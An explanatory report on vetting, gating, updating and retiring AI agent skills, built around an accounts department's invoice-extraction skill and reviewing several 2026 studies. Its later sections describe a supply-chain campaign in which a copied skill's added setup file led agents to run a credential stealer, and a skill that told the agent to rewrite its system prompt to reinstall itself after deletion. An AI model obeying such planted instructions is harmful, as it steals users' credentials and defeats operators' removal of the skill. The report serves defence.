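Warm skills are still not given to the agent in ordinary use. The system first looks for a set of them that works well together. It starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the skill that most raises the average success rate over three replays of the held-out tasks, stopping when no remaining skill improves it. The chosen skills become *Hot*, and the system puts them in the agent's prompt.

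This is a greedy search, which makes the best available choice at each step without reconsidering earlier ones. With 15 Warm skills there are 2¹⁵, or 32,768, possible sets, too many to test. The greedy search needs far fewer tests but can miss two skills that help only as a pair. Shang and colleagues accept that it doesn't guarantee the best set.

### What the gate achieved

They tested the method on Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of difficult command-line tasks graded by a program. The agent wrote skills from its runs on 50 tasks, the gate used 14 held-out tasks, and the final test used another 25. The agent ran on the Hy3 model and went through five rounds of solving tasks and writing skills. With three general skills written by hand, it succeeded on 46% of the 50 tasks used for skill writing.

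| Round | Success with every skill kept | Skills kept | Success with the gate | Hot skills |
| - | - | - | - | - |
| 1 | 48% | 35 | 52% | 5 |
| 2 | 60% | 68 | 58% | 15 |
| 3 | 62% | 105 | 62% | 25 |
| 4 | 52% | 141 | 68% | 30 |
| 5 | 50% | 179 | 72% | 37 |

The ungated agent improved until round 3 and then lost most of its gain, while the gated agent kept improving and ended with about a fifth as many skills. However, the ungated agent's fall from 62% to 50% is only six tasks, and the researchers' 95% intervals are about 30 points wide. They argue that chance could not produce such different curves, which is too confident given that they report only one five-round sequence for each method. It is also unclear whether the ungated agent peaked in round 2 or round 3. Their breakdown by difficulty implies that it solved 31 tasks in round 2 and 30 in round 3, the reverse of the headline figures.

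The 72% comes from the tasks that the agent used to write its skills, so Shang and colleagues treat it as an optimistic upper bound. On the 25 test tasks, the agent succeeded on 44% with its Hot skills and 32% with the hand-written ones, a difference of three tasks. There is no ungated result for those tasks, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the gate beats keeping every skill on unseen Terminal-Bench tasks.

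The researchers do make that comparison on a second benchmark, InterCode NL2Bash, where the agent turns a sentence into a single command. On its 200 tasks, the success rate was 57.5% with the hand-written skills, 65.5% with all 179 ungated skills and 69.0% with the 37 Hot ones. The agent solved seven more tasks with the gate than without it, which could be chance. The ungated library was supposedly contaminated but still beat the hand-written skills by 8 points. The researchers attribute this to the tasks being short and using few skills.

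The frozen Hot skills also helped four other models on the 25 test tasks, by 8 to 16 points, or two to four tasks each. This is encouraging for anyone importing skills, because the gains did not depend on using the model that wrote the skills. But all the models attempted the same 25 tasks, so the results are not fully independent.

#### Which checks mattered

Shang and colleagues also removed one part of the method at a time and measured the result on the original 50 tasks after round 5.

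| Part removed | Success | Hot skills |
| - | - | - |
| None | 72% | 37 |
| Metadata check | 70% | 37 |
| Model review | 68% | 40 |
| Search for a set that works together | 64% | 58 |
| Replay with and without the skill | 62% | 45 |

Removing the replay did the most harm, which fits the evidence from ACES that reviews of a skill's documentation don't predict its lift. Skipping the search for a compatible set let in 21 more skills and reduced the number of tasks solved by four, which is the study's most direct evidence of combinatorial contamination. Removing the metadata check or the model review made a difference of one and two tasks respectively, too small to interpret.

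The researchers conclude that each check catches a largely different class of harmful skill, but the success rates alone don't establish this. A list of the skills each check rejected would show how much the checks overlapped.

### Whether deletion undoes the harm

After round 5, the researchers deleted eight harmful skills from the ungated library but kept the later skills that the agent had written with those eight in its context. Success rose from 50% to 52%, a gain of about one task. This recovered 2 of the 12 points the agent had lost since its peak (17%), or 1.7 of 12.3 points (14%) according to a more detailed breakdown in the same paper.

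One of the harmful skills dealt with conflicts in git, a version-control program. With that skill in context, the agent had later written two more skills for merging and rebasing (two ways of combining changes). Both remained after the deletion, and the agent kept failing four of the seven git tasks in the test set. When the researchers also removed the descendants of all eight skills, the success rate reached about 56.7%, well short of the peak.

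Contamination is reversible in any library with backups, although Shang and colleagues call it irreversible. Restoring the library saved after round 3 would bring back the skills that produced 62%, and the agent would lose only what it had learned since. The partial recovery suggests that inherited mistakes are not the whole explanation. The agent still had 171 skills in its prompt after the first deletion, and the *EconSkills* result shows that too many skills can do harm even without inherited mistakes. Deleting the same number of skills at random would have helped to separate the effect of inherited mistakes from the effect of having too many skills.

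The experiment concerns skills that an agent wrote for itself, so applying its results to a downloaded skill is an inference. When `invoice-extraction` arrives, nothing in the department's library is derived from it. Deleting it a month later would fully remove it unless the agent had written new skills or notes from runs that used it. A log of the skills loaded in each run would make those easy to find. But deletion wouldn't correct the wrong totals already in the accounts, which is a better reason to test the skill before admission than the 17% figure.

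### What a small held-out set can miss

The replay check depends on 14 tasks. Suppose the agent normally succeeds on 60% of them and attempts each one three times with the new skill and three times without it. If all the runs are independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(2 × 0.6 × 0.4/42) ≈ 0.107,

or about 11 points. A skill that lowers the success rate by 10 points would therefore appear "not worse", and pass, about 17% of the time. The paper specifies three replays only for the search for a compatible set. If the individual check uses one, the chance rises to about 29%. Both figures are slightly low, because ties pass too. A skill that has no effect would fail nearly half the time, so the gate also throws away many harmless skills.

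The search for a compatible set can also overstate the gain, because it picks the best of up to 15 candidates on the same 14 tasks. Even if none of the 15 had any effect, the highest-scoring one would on average score about 13 points above its true success rate. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) found the same problem in a system that checked 20 revisions of a skill on 50 mathematics problems, where chance alone would typically make the best revision look 6.2 points better. Zhang and Long therefore recommend using fresh runs and shuffled labels to validate any rule that acts on measured gains.

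The method also takes more compute than its description suggests. A replay runs the agent, which calls a language model at every turn, although Shang and colleagues state that the replay requires no such calls. Their gated agent used 0.77 to 0.94 million tokens per run, so one pass through the 14 tasks would take at least 11 million. The ungated agent wrote about 35 skills per round. If the gated agent wrote as many, replaying each skill once would take up to 490 runs, compared with 150 runs to solve the round's 50 tasks three times.

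The researchers say the search needs at most 14 further replays per round. As they describe it, though, the search has to compare every remaining skill at each step. For 15 skills, that could mean 14 + 13 + … + 1 = 105 comparisons.

The department can still use the method despite these drawbacks. It is considering one skill, so it needs only one comparison with its existing library, and it can run that comparison on 120 invoices instead of 14 tasks.

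#### A larger test of the same idea

*Certified Long-Horizon Code Agent Evolution via Validation-Gated Skill Optimization* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that a gate is worth having. In its system, VALVE, a coding agent proposes skills as it works through about 1,000 tasks in one software project. VALVE adds a skill only if it raises success on 50 validation tasks by at least 2 points. The researchers then measured the result on 100 other tasks.

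They tested three models on four projects. Average success was 63.9% without learned skills, 64.9% when the agent kept every proposed skill and 78.9% with the gate. The gated agent beat the ungated one in all 12 combinations of model and project, by 2 to 31 percentage points. Without the gate, four of the 12 ended up worse than they started.

Even here, individual decisions are uncertain. Li and colleagues calculate that a gain measured on their 100 test tasks could overstate the true gain by 4.8 points, so a 2-point improvement on 50 tasks can't be firm evidence for any one proposal. The gate seems to work because its many decisions are right on average. The department is making only one decision, so it can't rely on that average.

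### When a person has to approve an action

A harmful skill can still pass tests like these. In *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, Metere (2026) proposes limiting the damage by tying a skill's freedom to the evidence for it. The proposal depends on whether an action is *reversible*, meaning that the runtime can restore the previous state from its own snapshot without anyone's help. Adding a row to a draft table is usually reversible, but paying a supplier or sending an email isn't.

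| Verification level | Evidence | When a person has to approve |
| - | - | - |
| Unverified | None | Before every irreversible action |
| Declared | A trusted signer has examined the skill and attests that it stays within its listed capabilities | Before an irreversible action outside the list |
| Tested | The skill has also passed runs with agents that try to do damage | As for "declared", but the runtime also stops the session if its log and the observed changes disagree |
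| Formal | A program has checked a proof that the skill stays within its list | As for "tested" |

A valid signature is not enough to verify a skill. The operator sets the level before a session starts, and the agent can't raise it or edit the skill without approval. Metere relaxes the approval requirement at higher levels because people who have to approve every action soon approve without looking, and their approvals then provide no protection.

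To reach "tested", a skill has to meet what Metere calls the biconditional criterion. Let D be the changes that someone can observe after a run, and S the actions that the log records as approved and completed. The run passes if

D = S,

comparing the type of action and its target. Every change needs a matching log entry, and every logged action needs a matching change. This exposes an action that bypassed approval, a false log entry, an action that silently failed, and one that changed the wrong file.

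Comparing D and S doesn't reveal wrong content. If a clerk approves a new entry in row 40 and the agent writes the subtotal there, D and S match. They also match if the agent reads the supplier list and leaks it through a channel that the log doesn't cover. Metere acknowledges both limits.

In 27,000 simulated runs, the criterion raised no false alarms and caught every planted fault. This mainly shows that the software implements the rule correctly, because the faults were the four kinds that the criterion catches by definition. The software also approved every irreversible action in those runs, including destructive ones. A skill could therefore earn the "tested" level while deleting records, provided that the log listed each deletion, because that level only shows that the log is accurate.

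The department can still use the approval rule, but for an invoice, the clerk should approve the content as well as the action, with the original invoice shown beside the proposed entry.

### Accept, quarantine, promote or reject

A department can admit a skill in stages instead of granting it full access or none. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026), a survey of 124 papers, reports that advanced systems increasingly do this. A skill may be tentative, quarantined, promoted, demoted or rolled back. Li explains that they do so because every kind of verifier misses some problems. Tests give precise answers, but only about a narrow set of cases. A model's review covers more but can drift or reward the wrong things. Judging a skill by its results in use takes little effort, but harm may occur before enough results come in.

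One system in the survey, PSN, accepts a change provisionally and reverses it if success on three recent tasks drops by more than 20%. With one run per task, a single new failure lowers success by 33 points, so any new failure triggers a reversal. This makes sense where reversal is easy, but it would remove many good changes.

Commercial products have a simpler version of staging. Anthropic's *Skills for enterprise*, a guide for administrators, describes an optional scan. A skill that passes can be used, one that raises a warning can be used but comes with a notice, and one that fails is blocked. The scan doesn't cover skills uploaded through Anthropic's API or skills the organisation had before it turned scanning on.

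Anthropic also advises administrators to test each skill alone and then alongside the existing ones, using three to five sample requests, including some that should not trigger it. This is a reasonable check for gross errors, but a skill that fails to load for one in five relevant requests would still pass a test of five such requests about a third of the time (0.8⁵).

*FINSKILLOPS* (2026) describes a more demanding rule, used in a system that answers questions about company filings. The system promotes a skill only if it improves results on the tasks it targets, causes no new failure on a protected set, and stays inactive on requests outside its scope. The protected set contains high-risk cases and questions that the system previously answered correctly. If a skill doesn't meet these conditions, the system can refuse it or defer the decision. Under this rule, easy gains can't offset a serious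 loss, as they can in an average success rate.

The accounts department could combine these ideas in a short policy, which it should write down before looking at the results.

| Decision | Condition | What the agent may do with the skill |
| - | - | - |
| Reject | The files don't match the reviewed hash, or the skill sends out data or hides instructions without a good explanation | Nothing |
| Quarantine | The package checks are clean, but the benefit is unclear or a protected case fails | Use it in the sandbox, on old invoices |
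| Accept on trial | On new invoices, with the other skills installed, the 95% interval for the lift is above zero, no protected case fails, and the skill stays inactive on unrelated requests | Prepare draft entries, which a clerk approves before posting |
| Promote | After 200 trial invoices, clerks are correcting fewer entries than they did without the skill | Load it for all staff, with the same approval before posting |

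Approval remains in the last row because an agent with a useful skill can still make many mistakes. If it succeeds on 72% of invoices, as the publisher claims, more than one entry in four is wrong, and someone has to check them all.

### The decision on `invoice-extraction`

The package checks found no problems, so the department has no grounds to reject the skill. But when the department counted the five crashes on scans as failures, its test on 120 invoices showed no clear benefit, so it must quarantine the skill under the policy.

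The crashes are a good reason to limit the skill to PDFs with selectable text and retest it. The department edits the description to exclude scans, records a new hash, and draws 120 new invoices with selectable text. This time the agent's other skills, including `payment-checks`, are installed in both conditions. Suppose the agent gets 20 invoices right only with `invoice-extraction` and 6 right only without it, and the skill stays inactive on a set of unrelated requests. The lift is then 11.7 points, with an interval of about 4 to 20.

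The protected set contains 20 old invoices whose bank details the department has altered. The agent holds all 20 without `invoice-extraction`, but with the skill it holds only 16 and enters the other four without opening `payment-checks`. The skill stays in quarantine, whatever its lift, because one fraudulent payment could cost more than months of faster data entry would save.

A control this important shouldn't depend on which file a model reads, so instead of merging the two skills, the department adds a short script that compares the bank details on every draft with the supplier's record and holds any draft that differs. The script holds all 20 altered invoices, and the other conditions are already met. The department accepts `invoice-extraction` on trial, for PDFs with selectable text only, and a clerk approves each entry before it reaches the accounts.

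## Updates, renewed checks and removal

The accounts department has accepted one exact version of `invoice-extraction` on trial. Its evidence covers that version used with one model, one PDF library and one set of other skills. All of these will change, and the publisher will make only some of the changes.

### Skills that became malicious after installation

In August 2026, Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* described a campaign on the skills.sh registry. On 2 July an attacker copied the whole repository of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, to a GitHub organisation with a similar name. The copied skills were genuine and had begun to collect installs by 5 July. On 11 July the attacker added a file of setup instructions in seven places. An agent that followed the instructions would download and run a program that searched the computer for passwords and login keys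 and sent them to the attacker. The skills kept their names, listings and install counts.

A review on 5 July would have found nothing wrong with the skill files. Pinning would have helped, because a hash of the whole folder changed when the new file appeared. Reading only `SKILL.md` might not have helped, because the main files described ordinary tasks and sent the agent to the setup file only when Paperclip needed installing or starting.

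Waiting a few days before each update would have given little protection, because the skills stayed on skills.sh for about three weeks after the change. The same attacker also published two malicious packages on PyPI, the main registry for Python code, but defenders spotted both within two hours.

The registry's counters recorded more than 1.7 million installs for this family of skills, but Zenity Labs doesn't know how many people the campaign harmed. Several skills from the same repository showed close to 300,000 installs each, and the total adds them together, so someone who installed the whole family could be counted about six times. Some installs also came before 11 July, and an install did no harm until an agent or user ran the malicious code. However, the counters leave out copies that people made elsewhere.

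Vercel, which runs skills.sh, and GitHub removed the listings and repositories within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity's researchers. Users had to manually remove the copies already on their machines, according to The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale*. Zenity sells agent security, so it benefits from alarming numbers, but the platforms' prompt removals support its basic account.

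### Which results survive a change

The department could repeat every check after every change. That is safe but wasteful, because a new version of the PDF library doesn't alter what the skill's instructions say. Cho and Gupta (2026), in *SCAFFOLD*, propose a rule for deciding which results to keep. Each result depends on premises, which are things that must be true for it to support a particular claim. If R is the full set of premises behind a result, then

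the old result carries over only if every premise in R still holds.

If nobody knows whether a premise holds, the result doesn't carry over. A result that carries over from one set of conditions to another also may not carry over in reverse. For example, a test in which a skill could only read files doesn't show what it will do with permission to delete them. Old failures need separate treatment, because a department that discarded them as out of date could hide a good reason to reject the skill.

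Cho and Gupta illustrate the rule with an invented skill for reconciling invoices. It has passed 12 checks, three in each of four groups: identity and permissions, reading the documents, calculating tax, and delivering the audit log. A new version of the tax engine then rounds amounts differently. Only the three tax checks depend on the old rounding, so the other nine results carry over. If one check costs k, and establishing what changed costs h, the saving is

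12k − (3k + h) = 9k − h.

If each check takes half an hour, reusing nine old results avoids four and a half hours of testing. Selective retesting saves time only if establishing what changed takes less than that. The old results also don't show that the whole process still works, so an end-to-end test may be necessary.

By the same arithmetic, the department should often rerun its lift test without deliberating much over whether to do so. The 240 runs cost about $72 and need little staff time once the sandbox exists, so h could easily exceed the saving. The rule is more useful for slow manual work, such as reading every file.

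Cho and Gupta ran no experiment, and they acknowledge that existing methods for choosing which software tests to repeat might make the same decisions as their rule. The rule also fails if the list of premises is incomplete. In one of their examples, a test of a backup skill checks that the file exists and has the right checksum. A database upgrade leaves both premises true but makes the backup impossible to restore. The list didn't include the premise that the backup can be restored, so the rule wrongly carries over the old result.

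The department could make this mistake with its script for catching changed bank details. The script uses no model, but its record of holding all 20 altered invoices still depends on the agent's model. It compares the supplier's record with the bank details on the draft, which the agent copies from the invoice. If a new model fills in those details from the supplier's record instead, the script compares the record with itself and lets a fraudulent invoice through.

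SkillGuard, a tool presented in *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2026), extracts a skill's assumptions about outside services, packages and settings from its documents, then tests whether they still hold. It raised no false alarms in 599 cases where nothing relevant had changed. With the best model tested, it found 76% of the problems in cases with a known change. An alarm from such a tool is a good reason to retest, but the tool misses about a quarter of the problems, so the absence of an alarm isn't enough reason to keep old results.

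For `invoice-extraction`, the rule gives roughly these decisions:

| Change | What carries over | What to renew |
| - | - | - |
| The publisher edits the instructions | The review of files whose hashes are unchanged | The review of edited files, the sandbox runs, the lift and the bank-details test |
| The PDF library has a new version | The review of the skill's own files | The dependency check and the script's output |
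| The department changes its model | The hashes and the review of files | All tests that involve the agent, including the runs without the skill |
| Another skill joins the library | The hashes and the review of files | The lift, the bank-details test and the test on unrelated requests |
| The exchange-rate service changes without notice | Results on invoices in euros | A few converted amounts, checked against another source |

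If the new version of the PDF library extracts exactly the same text from all 120 test invoices, the agent receives the same input as before, and the department does not need to measure the lift again. If the text differs, the department can start by retesting the affected invoices.

### Retiring a skill that keeps failing

The department can detect an edited file by its hash, but it has no comparable way to detect that suppliers have changed their layouts. Li observes that a skill can remain valid in form while becoming wrong in practice. The department therefore also has to monitor results, and it needs a rule for when to stop using a skill because of poor results.

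Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Library Drift*, tested such a rule on an agent that writes its own skills. "Library drift" is their name for what happens when accumulated skills make an agent less successful than it would be with none. Their system scores each skill by its recorded uses:

c = (successes − failures) / trials.

The system retires a skill after at least 100 trials if failures exceed successes by at least τ, as a share of all trials (c ≤ −τ). With its setting of τ = 0.10, it would retire a skill with 45 successes and 55 failures. It also allows at most 50 active skills and removes the lowest-scoring one to make room for another.

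The researchers used 100 programming problems that Claude Opus 4.7 didn't solve reliably, and held out 40 of them. Over 100 rounds of solving problems and revising the library, the success rate on the held-out problems rose from 25.8% to an average of 58.4% in the last ten rounds. The rate stayed flat when the system wrote skills but never showed them to the agent. In another variation, the system retired skills after only 20 trials and with τ = 0. Two active skills remained at the end, and the success rate fell by 1.9 points over the experiment.

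It is safer to say that hasty retirement eliminated the improvement than to conclude, as Zhang and colleagues do, that it does active harm, because 1.9 points is less than one problem in 40. None of their eight variations switched retirement off, so the study also doesn't show how much retirement contributed or what happens when a library grows without limit.

More seriously, the score, like Zep's trust value, ignores how the agent performs without the skill. Suppose an agent solves 26% of hard problems alone and 44% with a skill. The skill adds 18 percentage points, but its score is 0.44 − 0.56 = −0.12, so the system would retire it. On easy tasks, the system can make the opposite mistake. If the department's agent got 90% of invoices right alone and 60% with a skill, the score would be +0.20 and the system would keep the harmful skill.

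This also undermines the guarantee in *Ratchet* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), the longer version of the study. The guarantee limits how far average success can fall below the no-skill rate, but it assumes that the score is an unbiased estimate of the skill's contribution. Even if that were true, the guarantee would allow a fall of 35 points at the paper's settings, which is more than the agent's entire success rate without skills. The department can avoid the problem by processing a random sample of invoices without the skill each month and deciding whether to retire the skill by comparing success rates with and without it.

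### How false passes stop retirement

Any such rule needs the verifier to detect failures. In *How a Biased Judge Silently Disables Skill Retirement in Self-Evolving Agents*, also known as *The Blind Curator*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) worked out what happens when it misses them.

Let p be the share of a skill's runs that really succeed, and q the false-pass rate, which is the share of failed runs that the verifier labels as successes. Assume for now that the verifier never rejects a good run and that q is the same for every skill. The recorded success rate will then tend towards

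p + q(1 − p).

The score c equals twice the recorded success rate minus 1, so the condition c ≤ −τ means that the recorded rate must be at most (1 − τ)/2. For a skill that always fails, p is 0 and the recorded rate is q. Every better skill has a higher recorded rate. So if

q > (1 − τ)/2,

even a useless skill looks too good to retire. More data doesn't help, because it only brings the measured rate closer to a value on the wrong side of the threshold.

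With τ = 0.10, the system cannot retire any skill if the false-pass rate q is above 45%. At lower rates it still keeps many bad skills, because it retires a skill only if the skill's true success rate p is at most (0.45 − q)/(1 − q).

| False-pass rate | True success rate at or below which the system retires a skill |
| - | - |
| 0% | 45% |
| 20% | 31% |
| 40% | 8% |
| Above 45% | No skill qualifies |

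Real verifiers can exceed the limit. The tests that OpenSkill generated for its own skills had a false-pass rate of 58%. The limit is lower for the system described in *SkillMentor* (2026), which removes a skill when its success rate falls below 5%. By the same reasoning, a false-pass rate of just 5% would disable that rule.

Random errors do less damage because they turn successes into failures as well as failures into successes. If the verifier flips 20% of all labels at random, the system still retires skills with true success rates up to 42%, although it needs about 2.8 times as much data for the same precision. Zhang and colleagues claim that retirement tolerates any random error rate below 50%, but their formula gives a limit of 45% when τ = 0.10. Above that limit, even a skill that always fails appears to pass too often to be retired. They tested error rates only up to 40%.

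#### What the experiments found

The researchers had an agent write sections of research reports from fixed sets of evidence. A program checked citations and format, and the researchers treated its labels as correct. They falsified some of the labels that the system learned from but used the correct ones for the final evaluation. Each condition ran three times for 12 rounds.

On the first set of 71 sections, the system retired an average of 1.3 skills per run with correct labels, 0.7 to 1.0 with random errors, and 0 to 0.3 with false passes. These numbers are too small to show much. On a harder set of 58 sections, which gives better evidence, the system retired about seven skills per run with correct labels or random errors, but none once the false-pass rate reached 45%. On programming problems with a different model, retirements fell to 0.3 per run at a false-pass rate of 70%.

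So false passes seem to stop retirement in practice. The experiments don't show exactly where the limit is, because they covered only rates of 20%, 45% and 70%, and on the first set retirement had already stopped at 20%.

An operator could easily miss the problem. Total removals fell only modestly because the library's size limit kept pushing skills out, even though poor results no longer did. The quality of the reports also gave little warning. On the first set, success was 6.5 points lower at a false-pass rate of 45% than with correct labels, a difference of fewer than two of the 28 evaluation sections. A more sensitive comparison on the harder set detected no difference between the two libraries. The researchers rightly describe this as a silent failure, but these results also don't firmly establish that keeping the bad skills made the agent worse.

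#### Measuring the false-pass rate

Operators can measure the false-pass rate by planting known errors in good work and counting how many pass the check. When Zhang and colleagues did this in 155 report sections, their checking program caught every format or citation error, but only 5% of the altered numbers and none of the reversed claims, such as growth changed to decline. A judge model from a different family flagged 98.5% of the altered numbers and 92.7% of the reversed claims.

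A judge needs a low false-fail rate as well as a low false-pass rate. The judge model in the experiments passed only about 1% of bad sections but failed about 95% of good ones. With this judge, the system retired 10.3 skills per run on the first set, which the researchers take as a sign that retirement still worked. But this judge would give even a perfect skill a recorded success rate of about 5%, so the system would eventually retire good and bad skills alike.

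After a skill is admitted, the department relies mainly on the clerk who approves each draft, and that clerk may check less closely over time. To test this, the department could occasionally add drafts with known errors, including subtotals entered as totals, and remove them before posting. If the clerks catch every one of 59 such drafts, the false-pass rate for errors of that kind is probably below 5%.

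### Withdrawing a skill and what came from it

Suppose the department finds that the accepted version of `invoice-extraction` enters some credit notes as invoices. Within minutes, it can stop the agent from loading the skill, but it still has to correct the accounts and find anything the agent learned while using the skill.

To find derived material, the department lists every run that loaded the withdrawn version, then any skill or note the agent wrote from those runs, then any run that used those skills or notes, and so on until the list stops growing. Some of the listed material may be sound, so quarantining and retesting it makes more sense than deleting it immediately. Without this search, harm can persist after the withdrawn version is removed. In Shang and colleagues' experiment, deleting harmful skills but not their descendants recovered only 17% of the lost success, and SkillJack's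 attacks also continued after the poisoned records were gone.

Zep's service automates part of this. As Chalef and colleagues describe it, the fields of a skill, such as its steps and stopping conditions, cite the recorded events that support them. When a person deletes a source record or event, every skill that cites it becomes unavailable at once. Zep then schedules a repair of each affected skill, and a background job removes the deleted content. Blocking the skill first is sensible because agents could otherwise keep following it while it awaits repair. Chalef and colleagues mention no exception for skills with a high trust value.

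The deletion rule as described covers only cited sources, but a record may influence the model that writes a skill without being cited. Zep logs every source that the writing process reads, so an operator could search for those cases too. The `SKILL.md` that agents receive leaves out the evidence markers, so someone who finds an exported copy can't tell from that file what it came from. The evaluation of the service measured whether skills improved results and didn't test deletion.

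Removing a malicious skill takes more than deleting its folder. The Next Web reports that Zenity found a skill containing instructions for the agent to rewrite its own system prompt so that it would reinstall the skill after deletion. The department would therefore have to check the agent's standing instructions and settings or, preferably, restore them from a copy made before the installation. Zenity Labs advises treating both the agent and the computer as compromised if the skill's malicious program has run. If the department can't rule out that the program ran, it should replace every password and key the program could have reached, because an attacker could still use stolen credentials after the skill is deleted.

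Hashes of individual files are better for finding copies of a skill than its name or a hash of the whole folder. A name search would miss renamed copies, and a folder hash would miss copies with any small change. In the Paperclip campaign, the attacker put an identical setup file in all seven places, so one file hash would have found every copy of the file, whatever the skill's name.

### Records to keep from the first day

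The department can't do most of this unless it starts keeping records before anything goes wrong. Cho and Gupta recommend recording each claim with its evidence, test conditions, premises, known failures and the person who made the decision. Withdrawal also requires a record of what the agent did with the skill.

| Record | What it is needed for |
| - | - |
| A copy of every installed version, with a hash for each file | Seeing what an update changed, finding other copies and restoring an old version |
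| The source address and the exact version of each dependency | Tracing a report of a malicious publisher or package |
| For each test: the tasks, outputs, verifier, model, settings, other installed skills and premises | Deciding which results survive a change |
| For each run: the skill versions loaded, the files opened and the entries created | Finding runs and account entries that a bad skill affected |
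| For each outcome: who or what labelled it, and any later correction | Measuring the false-pass rate and deciding on retirement |
| Links from each new skill or note to the runs and skills behind it | Finding descendants |
| Commands and outgoing connections | Judging whether malicious code ran |
| Copies of the library and the agent's settings before each change | Returning to a known state |

The software that runs the agent should write these records, because agents often don't mention which skill they used. It should record the skill's hash each time the skill loads, not just at installation, since Claude Code can apply an edited `SKILL.md` during a session. The records should be kept where the agent can't edit them.

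Records should also cover retired skills. In Ratchet, Zhang and colleagues never delete a retired skill. They mark it as inactive and keep its history so that the system can reinstate it if retiring it was a mistake. Their system also saves copies of the library and restores the best one when success stays more than 10 points below its peak for five consecutive rounds. The department should store withdrawn skills outside every folder that the agent searches, and keep malicious ones only where nobody can run them by accident.

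Some of the records will contain suppliers' bank details, which the department may later have to delete. Before doing so, it should use the links to find and block any skill that relies on those records. It can then delete the records' contents but keep their identifiers and links, which it will need if another copy of one of those skills turns up.
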